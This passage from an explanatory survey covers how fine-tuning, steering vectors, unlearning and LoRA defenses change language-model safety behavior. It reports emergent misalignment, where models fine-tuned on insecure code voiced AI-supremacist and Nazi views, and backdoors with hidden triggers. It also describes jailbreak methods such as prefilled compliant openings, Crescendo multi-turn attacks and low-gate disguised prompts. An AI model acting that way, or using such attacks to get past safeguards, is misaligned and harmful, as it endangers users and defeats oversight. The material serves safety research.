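Fine-tuning can also change behavior that has no obvious connection to the training data. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant wrote code with a security flaw and didn't mention the flaw. The model then wrote insecure code on more than 80 percent of new coding tasks. It also said that AIs should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology and gave dangerous advice to people who had asked harmless questions, a pattern known as emergent misalignment.

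The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on a set of selected questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and the original never did. The rate was about 50 percent for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. These questions leave unusual room for alarming answers, so the rates would probably be lower in everyday use. Later experiments with other data found similar rates on larger sets of questions. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models trained on medical, financial and sports data gave misaligned answers to 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 percent of 168 prompts outside those subjects, with eight answers to each prompt.

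When Betley and colleagues trained a model on the same insecure code but had the user ask for the flaws, for example to teach a security class, the model did not become broadly misaligned. They suggest that the effect depends on the intent the assistant appears to have in the training data. Models trained to comply with harmful requests complied with them more often than the insecure-code models did, but did not show the same broad misalignment.

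Limiting the size of the weight change doesn't prevent emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues note that other researchers produced it with a single rank-one LoRA. Such an edit has few parameters, but it will act on most conversations if its input pattern u matches something they have in common.

### Why the broad solution is easier to learn

A model could in principle learn to give bad advice only about medicine. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Soligo and colleagues showing that the general solution is much easier to reach than this narrow one, on measures of efficiency and stability.

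A small example shows how a broad change can be more efficient. Suppose the first number in an activation is 1 whenever a user asks for advice, and the second is 1 when the subject is medicine. Medical questions are then (1, 1) and financial questions (1, 0). A rank-one edit with u = (1, 1) pushes toward bad advice with strength 2 on medical questions and 1 on financial ones. With u = (0, 2), the strength is still 2 on medical questions but zero on financial ones. The two edits fit medical training data equally well, but the narrow u has length 2 and the broad one 1.41, so the narrow edit changes the weights more. Gradient descent starting from u = 0 would find the broad edit, because every training input is (1, 1) and each step moves u in that direction.

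In this example, adding good financial advice to the data would favor the narrow edit. Betley and colleagues cite a study in which emergent misalignment appeared only when at least 75 percent of the training examples contained insecure code. However, Clarke and colleagues found with their reward-hacking examples that mixing in clean data can also tie the bad behavior more strongly to a particular prompt.

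Zhang and colleagues tested whether different learning-rate schedules could keep misalignment from spreading beyond the subject of the training data. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice. In most of their experiments, misalignment on other subjects grew as the model fitted its training data better, and no schedule produced a clearly better-behaved model at the same training loss. Their search covered only one model and one dataset, so a different training method might still prevent the spread. Betley and colleagues cite results in which suppressing misaligned activations during fine-tuning substantially reduced the spread.

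Training examples written by people can also cause broad misalignment. Zhang and colleagues used human answers to chemistry questions on an online forum, choosing the lowest-rated answer to each question for one dataset and the highest-rated answer for another. Both datasets caused some broad misalignment, and the low-rated answers caused more.

### How far the change spreads

Emergent misalignment affects some prompts more than others. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found they could estimate the effect on a prompt before fine-tuning. They ran the original model on the training prompts and averaged its activations, then measured how far the activation for each of 822 test prompts was from that average. After fine-tuning, the prompts closest to the training data produced the most harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average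 rank correlation between distance and harm was −0.73, where −1 would mean harm always fell as distance rose.

This fits the earlier account of a gradient step, whose effect on a new input depends on how well that input matches the training input. But the correlation overstates how well anyone could predict a single answer, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 similarly distant prompts and reported the layer that worked best. Small changes to a prompt also had large effects that distance did not reliably predict. Adding one or a few random tokens to a question could move the average harm score for its answers by more than 50 points on a 100-point scale.

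The format of the training data mattered as much as its subject. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer code and insecure code as ordinary advice, keeping the content the same, and this reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5 percent. Betley and colleagues likewise found that models trained on insecure code gave more misaligned answers when asked to reply in the form of Python code. Someone who tests such a model only in ordinary conversation could therefore underestimate the damage.

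Answer length can mislead researchers too. In *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong et al., 2026), a model misaligned by training on risky financial advice seemed to recover after 40 examples of sound advice, and then seemed immune to more risky advice. But the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones. After the researchers matched the lengths, a second round of training on risky advice misaligned the model again.

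Some researchers explain emergent misalignment as the model taking on an evil persona. Li and colleagues dispute this because models told to be evil did not show the same fall in harm with distance. Their results support the objection for three of the four models they compared. In the fourth, OLMo, the correlation between harm and distance was −0.66 with the evil prompt and −0.65 after fine-tuning, so the test doesn't distinguish the two explanations.

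Their stronger result comes from an activation edit meant to repair a misaligned model. They took an OLMo model trained on bad medical advice, which gave misaligned answers 4.5 percent of the time, and removed a "misalignment direction" from its activations. The rate fell to 1.3 percent when the direction came from that same model, but rose to 15.3 percent when it came from a copy trained on insecure code. So an activation edit that corrects one fine-tuned model can make another worse, even when both started from the same weights and became misaligned in what looks like the same way.

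### Limiting the spread

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured the spread of a trained behavior across five models from several families. They fine-tuned the models to give unsafe advice or to be sycophantic on one subject, then counted how often they behaved that way on others. If p is the rate on the training subject and q is the rate on another subject, the results for each pair of subjects fell close to a line,

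Φ⁻¹(q) = α + βΦ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on a bell curve: 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent becomes 1 and 98 percent becomes 2. The slope β shows how quickly the behavior appears on the new subject as the model learns it on the old one.

Changing the rank of a LoRA or penalizing large weights hardly changed the slope. These choices reduced the spread mainly by making the model learn less. Training only the last three layers changed the slope more. For the spread from unsafe medical advice to unsafe do-it-yourself advice, the slope was 0.37 after training the last three layers and 0.63 after training the first three. If α were −0.5 in both cases, a model that gave unsafe medical advice 98 percent of the time would give unsafe do-it-yourself advice 59 percent of the time after late-layer training and 78 percent after early-layer training, so late-layer training limits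 the spread but does not prevent it.

Sycophancy spread more easily. A model trained to flatter users on legal questions flattered them about as often on financial, security and sports questions, whichever layers the researchers trained. This suggests that the engineer's chatbot could pick up sycophancy from a small amount of flattering data on any subject. Mukherjee and colleagues tested only harmful training, so their results don't show whether training for frankness would spread as well.

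They also steered one of the models, Qwen2.5-14B, toward unsafe advice, using vectors made from the activations of a fine-tuned copy. Steering produced the most unsafe answers at the middle layers. Unlike with fine-tuning, the slope showed no consistent trend from early to late layers, though it was hard to measure where steering had little effect. Choosing a late layer can therefore limit how far a weight edit spreads to other contexts, but there is no sign that it does the same for a steering vector. Limiting a steering vector may instead require varying its strength with the input. In one test by Hsu and colleagues, CLAS made one field of a structured answer more positive and another more negative while leaving a copied passage between them intact, which a vector of fixed strength could not do.

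## How long each kind of edit lasts

If an engineer stops steering a chatbot toward frankness partway through a reply, the words already written and the key-value cache can both prolong the effect. The words alone might keep the rest of the reply frank, because a model tends to continue in the manner it started. To find out whether the cache contributes separately, researchers have to use the same words and compare how the model continues from a cache computed with steering and one computed without it.

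In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) wrote both sides of a short first exchange. They ran a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model over it while adding a vector for a concept, such as "death" or "bread", to the middle third of the model's layers. They then removed the vector and asked the model whether anyone had injected a concept. The text was identical with and without the vector, so any difference in the answer had to come through the cache.

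When the researchers asked the question alone, the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.3 percent after an injection and 0.2 percent without one. When the prompt also included a document on how a model might access its earlier states, the figures were 39.9 and 0.8 percent, so asking alone had revealed little of the effect. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also applied the unembedding matrix to the residual stream at earlier layers, which gives a provisional answer at each one. After an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100 percent around layers 58 to 62 of 64, then fell sharply in the last few layers.

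The cache preserved some of the vector's content too. With nine concepts to choose from, the provisional answers under the most favorable prompt were correct 99.9 percent of the time for "programming" and 89 percent of the time for "death", but never for "cats" or "bread". Part of the shift toward "yes" may be due to general confusion, because injections also moved the answers to questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points. But confusion doesn't explain how the model could identify the concept. The document that helped elsewhere lowered accuracy in Llama 3.3 70B from 75.2 to 37.9 percent.

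In another version, the prompt falsely stated that researchers had fine-tuned Qwen's weights toward a concept. Qwen detected the injection about as well as when the prompt correctly described a change to its activations. It could report a change, but apparently could not distinguish an activation edit from a weight edit.

Earlier activations can also affect how a model explains its own words. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) inserted the out-of-place word "bread" as a reply from Claude Opus 4.1. In the next turn, the model called the word an accident. When Lindsey injected a vector for bread into the activations before that reply, the model accepted the word as intentional. A user who asks the chatbot why it was so blunt two messages ago might therefore get an explanation influenced by a vector that the engineer has already removed.

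### Noticing a vector and resisting it

A vector's effect may vary even when it is left on throughout an answer, because the model may notice the change and work against it. Lindsey told Claude models that researchers might inject a "thought" into their activations, then asked whether they detected one. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injection and correctly named the concept about 20 percent of the time. An answer counted only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so it could not have learned of the injection by reading its own words. The publicly released Claude models made no false reports in 100 trials without an injection.

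The model still failed to detect most injections. It usually answered that there was no injected thought when the vector was weak, and a strong vector made it write about the concept instead of reporting the injection. For example, after an injection of "dust", it described a speck of dust.

These models date from 2025, and their scores may understate what models can do. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found the same ability in post-trained open-weight models, but not in base models. Removing the directions responsible for refusals improved detection by 53 percent, and adding a trained bias vector improved it by 75 percent on concepts outside the training set. Neither change added many false reports.

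Some models correct themselves in the middle of an answer. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models for explanations, such as how to calculate a probability, while steering every token toward an unrelated concept. They set the strength of each steering vector so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B, steered toward body positions, began explaining probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly relevant explanation.

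Llama 3.3 70B started over in 7.4 percent of its steered answers, and the new attempt was better in about half of those, or 3.8 percent of all steered answers. The other four models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, recovered in less than 1 percent. Without steering, the researchers saw no restarts in 7,892 answers. They counted only explicit restarts, not any cases where a model drifted back to the subject without saying so.

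A model can restart its answer without detecting the steering vector, because its own off-topic text in the context can be enough to prompt a correction. McKenzie and colleagues took the off-topic openings of answers that had later recovered and gave them to the same model without steering. The model restarted in 7 to 13.5 percent of cases, and the answer improved in about 95 percent of those. In a matched test with steering on, restarts were rarer, at 2 to 3 percent of cases, and only about half of them improved the answer.

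The improvement after a restart is harder to explain. In 447 cases, the researchers kept steering the model and scored the text it wrote next. The average score was 8.7 with no opening text, 30.4 after a relevant passage of matching length from an unsteered answer, and 54.5 after the model's own correction. Earlier text can therefore weaken the effect of a vector that is still active, just as steered text can prolong the effect of a vector that has been removed. But relevant text accounts for only about half of the improvement. The rest might come from the wording of the correction, or from other parts of the network that become active when the model corrects itself.

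Telling the model to get back on track if it noticed it was off-topic raised the recovery rate from 3.8 to 14.8 percent. Training was less successful. When McKenzie and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on examples of self-correction, it restarted more often, but its restarts were no more likely to succeed.

Training a model to detect steering vectors can make it easier to steer. *Steering Awareness* (2025) fine-tuned seven models to report injected vectors. The best model detected 95.5 percent of concepts it had not seen in training, with no false reports on unsteered inputs. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the trained models were 4 to 25 percentage points more susceptible to steering than before.

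Judging by the recovery rates, a vector of moderate strength should usually keep working to the end of an answer from the engineer's chatbot. But those rates were measured with vectors unrelated to the question. A vector that makes replies franker would still leave an answer about arithmetic on topic, so the model would probably be less likely to start over. McKenzie and colleagues list steering toward honesty or harmful content among the cases that still need testing.

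### From one conversation to the next

An activation edit affects a new conversation only if the software applies it again. This often suits the company running the chatbot, which can test the model with and without the frankness vector on the same day and remove the vector within minutes if users complain.

For an overseer, such as a regulator or a lab's safety team, an activation edit is a limited safeguard because it protects only the copies of the model that run with the right software. For example, Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, stop a model from answering harmful questions by clamping sparse-autoencoder features under certain conditions, while keeping its performance on harmless ones. That can work well on a company's own servers. But if the company publishes the weights or someone steals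 them, they still contain the hazardous knowledge, and whoever has them can run the model without the clamp.

A weight edit is saved in the model file, so it stays in every copy without the next user having to do anything. This also makes harmful edits hard to recall. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues) reports that more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has removed the direction behind refusals. Users have downloaded some of these models millions of times, and no developer can restore the refusals in those copies.

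Harabor and colleagues point out that whoever removed the refusals could also have added a backdoor. A user who compared the file with the original would find changed weights, but every abliterated model has those, so the comparison would not show whether there is a backdoor.

### What further training erodes

A weight edit stays in the model file until someone trains the model again, which may weaken the edit unintentionally. *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* cites a finding by Qi and colleagues that fine-tuning on widely used and apparently harmless datasets can weaken a model's safety training. A developer who adapts a chatbot to answer tax questions could end up with one that also helps with requests it used to refuse.

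In a newer example, *Steering Awareness*, models learned to report injected vectors, a skill with no obvious connection to refusing harmful requests. After the training, with no steering applied, their rate of compliance with the harmful requests in the AdvBench test set was 22 percentage points higher.

One possible reason is that safety depends on a small part of the network. *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* found that the neurons consistently important for handling harmful queries make up less than 1 percent of a model's parameters, are mostly in the attention layers, and differ from one language to another. Training that changes only a few of these neurons could do a lot of damage. But a small mechanism isn't always fragile, since a backdoor may also be small and there are reasons to expect it to last.

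The dot product in a gradient step suggests a better explanation. Suppose a model's tendency to comply with a request is w · x, where the first entry of x is 1 for any request and the second is 1 if the request is harmful. After safety training, w = (1, −3). A harmless request, (1, 0), scores 1 and the model complies. A harmful one, (1, 1), scores −2 and the model refuses. A developer then fine-tunes the model on helpful answers to harmless requests. The model already complies with these requests, but its wording differs from the wording in the data, so the loss is high and training continues. If these steps also strengthen compliance, they add a multiple of (1, 0) to w. Once w reaches (4, −3), a harmful request scores 1 and the model complies, even though the −3 from safety training is unchanged.

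Next, let w · x be the tendency to write insecure code, where the second entry of x is 1 if the prompt contains a backdoor's trigger. With w = (−2, 3), the score is −2 on ordinary prompts and 1 when the trigger appears. A developer then gives the model safety training on ordinary prompts. The model already writes safe code on these, so the loss is low and w hardly changes. Even if w reaches (−2.5, 3), the score with the trigger is still 0.5, and the model writes insecure code.

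On this account, how long a trained behavior lasts depends on whether later training uses inputs like those that elicit it and corrects the model's outputs on them. Ordinary requests have much in common with harmful ones, so almost any later fine-tuning could weaken safety training, while a backdoor is vulnerable mainly to training that includes its trigger. Real models have many layers and shared neurons, so changes elsewhere could still erode a backdoor, and the example doesn't show how often that happens.

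A developer who knew the trigger could include it in the safety data, but triggers are hard to find. One of the models that Shone and Dunlap gave to an auditor would talk about Israeli food only if the year was 2027. The behavior never appeared because no test prompt mentioned that year. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* presents a benchmark covering several kinds of attack, including a backdoor designed to escape detection. Some of the techniques it tested could flag a poisoned model, but none could reliably bring out the hidden behavior.

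Further training doesn't change a steering vector, but it does change the network the vector is applied to. The refusal vector from Panickssery and colleagues still worked when moved from a base model to its chat version, but the misalignment direction from Li and colleagues did harm in a different fine-tune of the same model. An engineer who updates the chatbot should test the frankness vector again before using it.

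### Knowledge that unlearning hides

Unlearning is a weight edit that has to last. A developer trains a model to lose hazardous knowledge, such as how to break into computer systems, and hopes nobody can restore it. The usual test is a four-option multiple-choice exam, on which a model that has lost all of this knowledge should score about 25 percent, the same as guessing.

A low test score after unlearning doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), describes an experiment that Deeb and Roger published in 2024. They fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the facts the models were supposed to have forgotten, then tested them on others that no one could infer from the first group. Accuracy on these rose to as much as 88 percent of its original level. The fine-tuning data didn't contain those facts, so the models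 must still have stored them.

In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap studied public models trained by various methods to forget the material behind WMDP-cyber, a set of 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. They compared the probabilities that a model gave to the full text of each answer, instead of asking it for a letter from A to D. As 新智元 reports, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning. Some models that scored near chance when asked for a letter had lost little more than the ability to pick the right one.

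Shone and Dunlap found that the methods lowered the scores in two main ways. Four methods (gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR) suppress the right answer in the late layers, after it seems to have formed partway through the network. They do this by raising the activity of neurons that respond to all kinds of text, usually to 3 to 50 times its former level, and to hundreds of times with TAR.

Other methods create something like a backdoor that scrambles the model's internal computation when text about cybersecurity appears. The methods that look most successful on the ordinary exam belong to this group. They may also do better on new cybersecurity questions, because the trigger is the subject rather than a particular sentence.

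Two repairs showed that knowledge remained in the models after unlearning. In several models, the researchers returned a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their state before unlearning, and some of the suppressed answers ranked first again. For two unlearning methods, K-FADE and CUT, they found the single direction in which unlearning had shifted the activations on cybersecurity questions. Removing that direction, a simple activation edit, undid most of the weight edit's effect and raised the share of questions where the right answer ranked first from 32–47 percent to 72–84 percent.

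The repairs are stronger evidence that the knowledge survived than the exam is, because ranking the right answer first among four takes only recognition, which is much less than a hacker needs. For 15 of the 18 facts tested in their companion study, Shone and Dunlap had to change between 44 and 273 neurons to remove a single fact. A few dozen restored neurons are therefore unlikely to have supplied many answers alone, so most of the information must have been elsewhere in the network. The results for K-FADE and CUT also mean that a model can do badly on the stricter test and still have the knowledge, so the nine models that fell short of the threshold have not necessarily forgotten more than the other 14.

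In a more thorough removal of a fact, changing the neurons that help a model recall who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude* made it name Jorge Luis Borges instead of Gabriel García Márquez. The model still had the information that the author was a famous Latin American writer.

Shone and Dunlap conclude that most of the methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge. Similarly, the rats that Nabavi and colleagues treated with LTD showed no fear, but a later treatment brought it back. Hiding an answer is still useful when users can only send prompts to a company's server, but it is a poor safeguard for a model that anyone can download and retrain.

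### Leaving the knowledge out

A developer can avoid the problem by never teaching the model the hazardous material. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) argues for filtering it out of the pretraining data to build tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight models. The unlearning results help explain why. If the knowledge is in the weights, an attacker only has to find what is blocking it, and a small amount of training or projecting out one direction may be enough. Filtering forces the attacker to find the material and teach it to the model.

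Filtering can't change a model that has already been trained. It also removes knowledge that some users need for good purposes, such as defending a network. A company could train a filtered model for the public and an unfiltered one for approved experts, but Anthropic considers training several separate frontier models prohibitively expensive.

Anthropic and AE Studio have tried a compromise called GRAM (Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules). The model has an extra module for each category of dual-use knowledge, meaning knowledge with both helpful and harmful uses. Training data in one of these categories update only the matching module. The developer can later remove that module and release the rest of the model. Like an activation edit, the removal can be undone, but only by someone who has the complete file. Anthropic calls the results preliminary and has not used the method in its production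 models.

### Steering against a backdoor

Since one projected direction could undo much of an unlearning method, steering might also switch off a backdoor. Harabor and colleagues tested this in November 2026 on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. They imagined a user who has downloaded an abliterated model, suspects it contains a backdoor, and wants to neutralize it without knowing the trigger.

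One experiment took a direction from six questions that Anthropic had used in earlier work on detecting backdoored models with simple probes. Steering along it worked no better than steering along random directions. No single steering setting disabled the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking the model. A direction built from the backdoor's trigger worked better, but the hypothetical user wouldn't have the trigger.

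A direction that helps detect a backdoor may not help cause the behavior. Pushing by a fixed amount also disturbs prompts without the trigger. Suppose the backdoor adds (u · x)v to the residual stream, and u · x is 5 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. Subtracting 5v cancels the backdoor on prompts with the trigger, but it also shifts the residual stream by −5v on every other prompt, where there is nothing to cancel. Removing the trigger's direction from x would set u · x to zero and leave ordinary prompts almost unchanged, which may be why the direction built from the trigger did better.

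Shone and Dunlap could reverse unlearning more easily because they knew which text set off the mechanism and could compare each model with its version from before the training. The user of an abliterated model may also have the original for comparison, but much of the difference between the two models would come from the removal of refusals.

Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to written answers. A user who checked only a score such as MMLU might believe that strong steering had made the model safe with little loss of ability, when in fact the model could no longer write properly.

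An investigator might be able to recover a backdoor's trigger from the behavior it causes. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the investigator already knows what the backdoor makes a model do, but not when. They considered only triggers with a meaning, such as "the year is 2028", not arbitrary strings of characters. They trained steering vectors that produced the bad behavior without the trigger, then compared these vectors with the features of a sparse autoencoder to see what the vectors represented. The method identified the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

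## How each kind of edit holds up against adversarial prompts

Suppose a company edits its chatbot's activations or weights to make it refuse dangerous requests, and a user wants an answer anyway. The user can send any text, read the replies and try again, but can't see or change the weights, the steering vector or the software that applies it. Security researchers call a set of assumptions like this a threat model. A user who had the weights could undo either kind of edit.

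### Fixed prompts and adaptive attackers

The easiest test of a defense uses a fixed set of prompts written without that defense in mind. A harder test uses an adaptive attacker, usually another language model, which reads the defended model's replies and revises its prompts. Some adaptive attackers rewrite a single message, while others spread a request over several turns. The hardest tests also let the attacker use details of how the defense works to search for ways around it.

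*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* reviews earlier work in which defenses that held against fixed prompts repeatedly failed once attackers optimized against them. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that a real attacker who learns about a defense will probably optimize against it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) therefore considers an evaluation convincing only if the attacker designs the attack around the defense and has no artificial limit on computing power. Few tests of activation edits or weight edits meet that standard.

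### What a prompt can do to an activation edit

A prompt can't remove an activation edit, because the software applies it whatever the user writes. This is an advantage over a system prompt (the operator's instructions at the start of a conversation), which a user can contradict. Wu, Yu and colleagues trained small edits to stop Gemma models from mentioning particular concepts (*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, 2025). The edits kept working under adversarial prompts that defeated the same restriction when it was written as a prompt.

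Steering's advantage over system prompts grows in long conversations. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional adapters*, inserted passages from Project Gutenberg between a system prompt and an adversarial prompt. As the passages got longer, the system prompt protected a small Qwen model less and less, until the model did worse than with no system prompt. Steering and LoRAs both kept working because they acted at every token, so steering does not have this advantage over weight edits.

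A prompt can change the same activations that activation editing modifies. In *The Assistant Axis*, the content of a user's latest message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in where the model's next reply fell along the axis.

Suppose a model refuses whenever an activation's projection onto some direction is above 2. A plainly worded harmful request gives a projection of 1.5, and a steering vector adds 1, bringing it to 2.5, so the model refuses. An attacker then rewords the request until the projection is 0.5. The vector raises it to 1.5, so the model complies. A vector that added 2 would stop this prompt too, but a harmless question about cleaning products might also start at 0.5, and the model would refuse it.

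### Safety training and the first few tokens

A prompt can't remove a weight edit either, but ordinary safety training acts mostly on the first few tokens of an answer, as Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. The model learns to open with words such as "I can't", and the rest of the answer follows from that opening. The training does much less to change what the model writes after a compliant opening.

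The probability of a harmful answer is roughly

P(harmful answer) = P(compliant opening) × P(harmful continuation after that opening)

Suppose training lowers the probability of a compliant opening to 2 percent but leaves the probability of a harmful answer after such an opening at 95 percent. The model then gives a harmful answer 1.9 percent of the time. A prompt that raises the probability of a compliant opening to 90 percent will succeed 85.5 percent of the time. If training had also lowered the second probability to 10 percent, the same prompt would succeed only 9 percent of the time.

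*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) measured this weakness in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The model complied with 12.4 percent of harmful requests when asked directly, and with 84.9 percent when the researchers had already written the start of a compliant answer. A user who can only send prompts usually can't write part of the model's reply, but a prompt that gets the model to begin a compliant answer exploits the same weakness.

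Qi and colleagues suggested protecting the model's early tokens from change during later fine-tuning. More recent work tries to make the training act further into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained three models in stages and measured how strongly the training suppressed unsafe text at each position. Total suppression was about three times as large as with standard preference training, and the average between tokens 20 and 100 was 9.0 rather than 3.3. The models also held up better when an unsafe answer had already begun.

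A model's activations may indicate that an answer is harmful even while the model is writing it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found only a weak signal of harm in the activations of the answer's own words. The signal became much clearer when the researchers inserted the special tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn. A defense could therefore check for harm partway through an answer instead of relying on the opening.

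### Clamping and capping

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) defended Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, by clamping one sparse autoencoder feature at a high value. To find the feature, they recorded which features were active while the model refused a single harmful request, then tested which of these increased refusals most. They tested this defense with fixed single-message prompts and with Crescendo, an adaptive attack that leads up to a harmful request over several turns.

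| Defense | Unsafe prompts refused | Crescendo success | Safe prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 55.9% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| System prompt | 69.5% | 29.4% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
| Feature clamped to 10 | 90.7% | 42.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Feature clamped to 12 | 96.0% | 32.6% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

At the higher clamp setting, the model refused more than two thirds of safe prompts, and its math score fell by more than half. It never refused a benchmark question, so the lower scores reflect lost ability. A system prompt stopped slightly more Crescendo attacks than this clamp did, with almost no loss of ability. But the Crescendo tests covered only five topics, and the clamp did better than the system prompt on two of them, so different topics could have reversed the order.

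Capping should reduce a model's ability less than an edit that is always applied, because it changes activations only when they fall below a minimum. *The Assistant Axis* tested it with 1,100 fixed prompts, each of which paired a harmful question with a persona likely to answer it. Without a defense, models gave harmful answers to 65.3 to 88.5 percent of these prompts, depending on the model, and to 0.5 to 4.5 percent of the same questions without a persona. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60 percent without lowering ability on four benchmarks.

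A 60 percent cut from those starting rates would still leave 26 to 35 percent of the attacks working. The researchers chose the layers and the minimum using results from these same tests, so the results may overstate how well the method works on new prompts. None of the four benchmarks measures how often a model refuses harmless requests.

The attacks in this test were not tailored to the cap. An adaptive attacker could look for harmful requests that the model answers without leaving its assistant persona, because the cap would not change those answers. That may be difficult, because Qwen 3 32B very rarely gave harmful answers when its activations were near the assistant end of the axis. But distance from the assistant end only roughly predicts harm. Playing an angel and playing a demon moved the model about equally far from that end, but the model gave more harmful answers as a demon.

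### Training weights to redirect activations

Zou and colleagues' circuit breakers are a weight edit whose training target is a change in the activations. The researchers trained a LoRA on two collections of text. For harmful text, the loss is

max(0, cos(h, h′))

where h is the original model's activation and h′ is the edited model's. This loss is zero once the two are perpendicular, at which point later layers no longer get the activations they would use to continue the harmful answer. For ordinary text, the loss is the distance between h and h′, which discourages any change. Zou and colleagues argued that the activations behind a harmful answer don't depend on the attack that produced it, so the defense should work against attacks absent from its training.

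In their ten tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, average attack success fell from 38.1 to 3.8 percent. When the researchers wrote the start of the model's answer, attack success fell from 84.9 to 3.3 percent. The model's average score on several ability benchmarks fell only from 68.8 to 68.3. One of the adaptive attacks, in which a language model repeatedly revised a single message, had its success rate fall from 18.7 to 7.5 percent.

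Circuit breakers did worse in later tests. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) reached a 100 percent attack success rate by optimizing the vectors that represent the input tokens. A user who can only send text can't do this, but can run a multi-turn attack. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) ran 20 automated Crescendo attacks on the circuit-breaker model for each of ten harmful goals. An automated judge scored 54.2 percent of the attacks as successful, only slightly fewer than for the original Llama model.

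To find out why, Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish harmful from harmless text by the model's activations. The probe was 99.9 percent accurate on new single-turn examples. They then applied it to the final harmful answers from five successful attacks, which they had checked by hand. As they included more of the preceding conversation, the probe classified fewer of the answer's tokens as harmful, although the tokens were the same.

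This is good evidence that the activations a harmful answer produces can depend on how an attacker obtains it. A defense trained on single exchanges can miss the same content at the end of a long conversation. But the probe read activations at the answer's own tokens, where *Any-Depth Alignment* found that the model's signal of harm is weak. Checking other tokens might work better.

### A LoRA with a gate

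*CLEAR* (2026) describes a LoRA whose strength depends on the model's activations. Each edited layer computes

(W + gΔW)x

where a small network, the gate, reads the activations for the prompt and sets g between 0 and 1. A harmless prompt should get a g near 0, which leaves the model almost unchanged, and a harmful one should get a g near 1. The researchers trained the gate and the LoRA together on about 260,000 examples. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

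| Version | Harmful requests answered | Safe prompts refused | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.3% | 2.8% | 75.1% | 66.8% |
| Full fine-tuning | 2.0% | 10.8% | 66.3% | 63.9% |
| LoRA, always on | 0.0% | 6.4% | 66.7% | 64.2% |
| CLEAR | 0.5% | 4.8% | 73.5% | 63.6% |
| Circuit breakers | 15.5% | 2.4% | 76.4% | 66.2% |

The always-on LoRA blocked slightly more harmful requests than CLEAR, so the gate's main benefit was preserving math ability. The gate also reduced wrongful refusals in this model, but in Gemma-2-2B, CLEAR refused 9.6 percent of safe prompts, compared with 4.4 percent for the always-on LoRA. The low refusal rate for circuit breakers may be partly due to their training, which included the prompt set this test was drawn from.

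The fall from 32.3 to 0.5 percent is also a weaker result than it seems, because the researchers gave the model harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, without disguising them. The starting rate also depends on the test. For direct HarmBench requests to the same undefended model, Zou and colleagues measured 12.4 percent, and Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, measured 2 percent. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) does not compare published success rates for multi-turn attacks because studies use different requests, turn limits, model versions, judges and stopping rules. A change measured within one study is more informative than a difference between two studies.

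The gate also gives attackers a new target. If a disguised request gets a g of 0.05, the model applies only a twentieth of the safety change. The gate sets g only once, from the prompt, before the answer begins, so the defense can't respond to what the model then writes. The researchers acknowledge that harmful prompts with low scores can bypass the LoRA, and they tested only single-turn requests.

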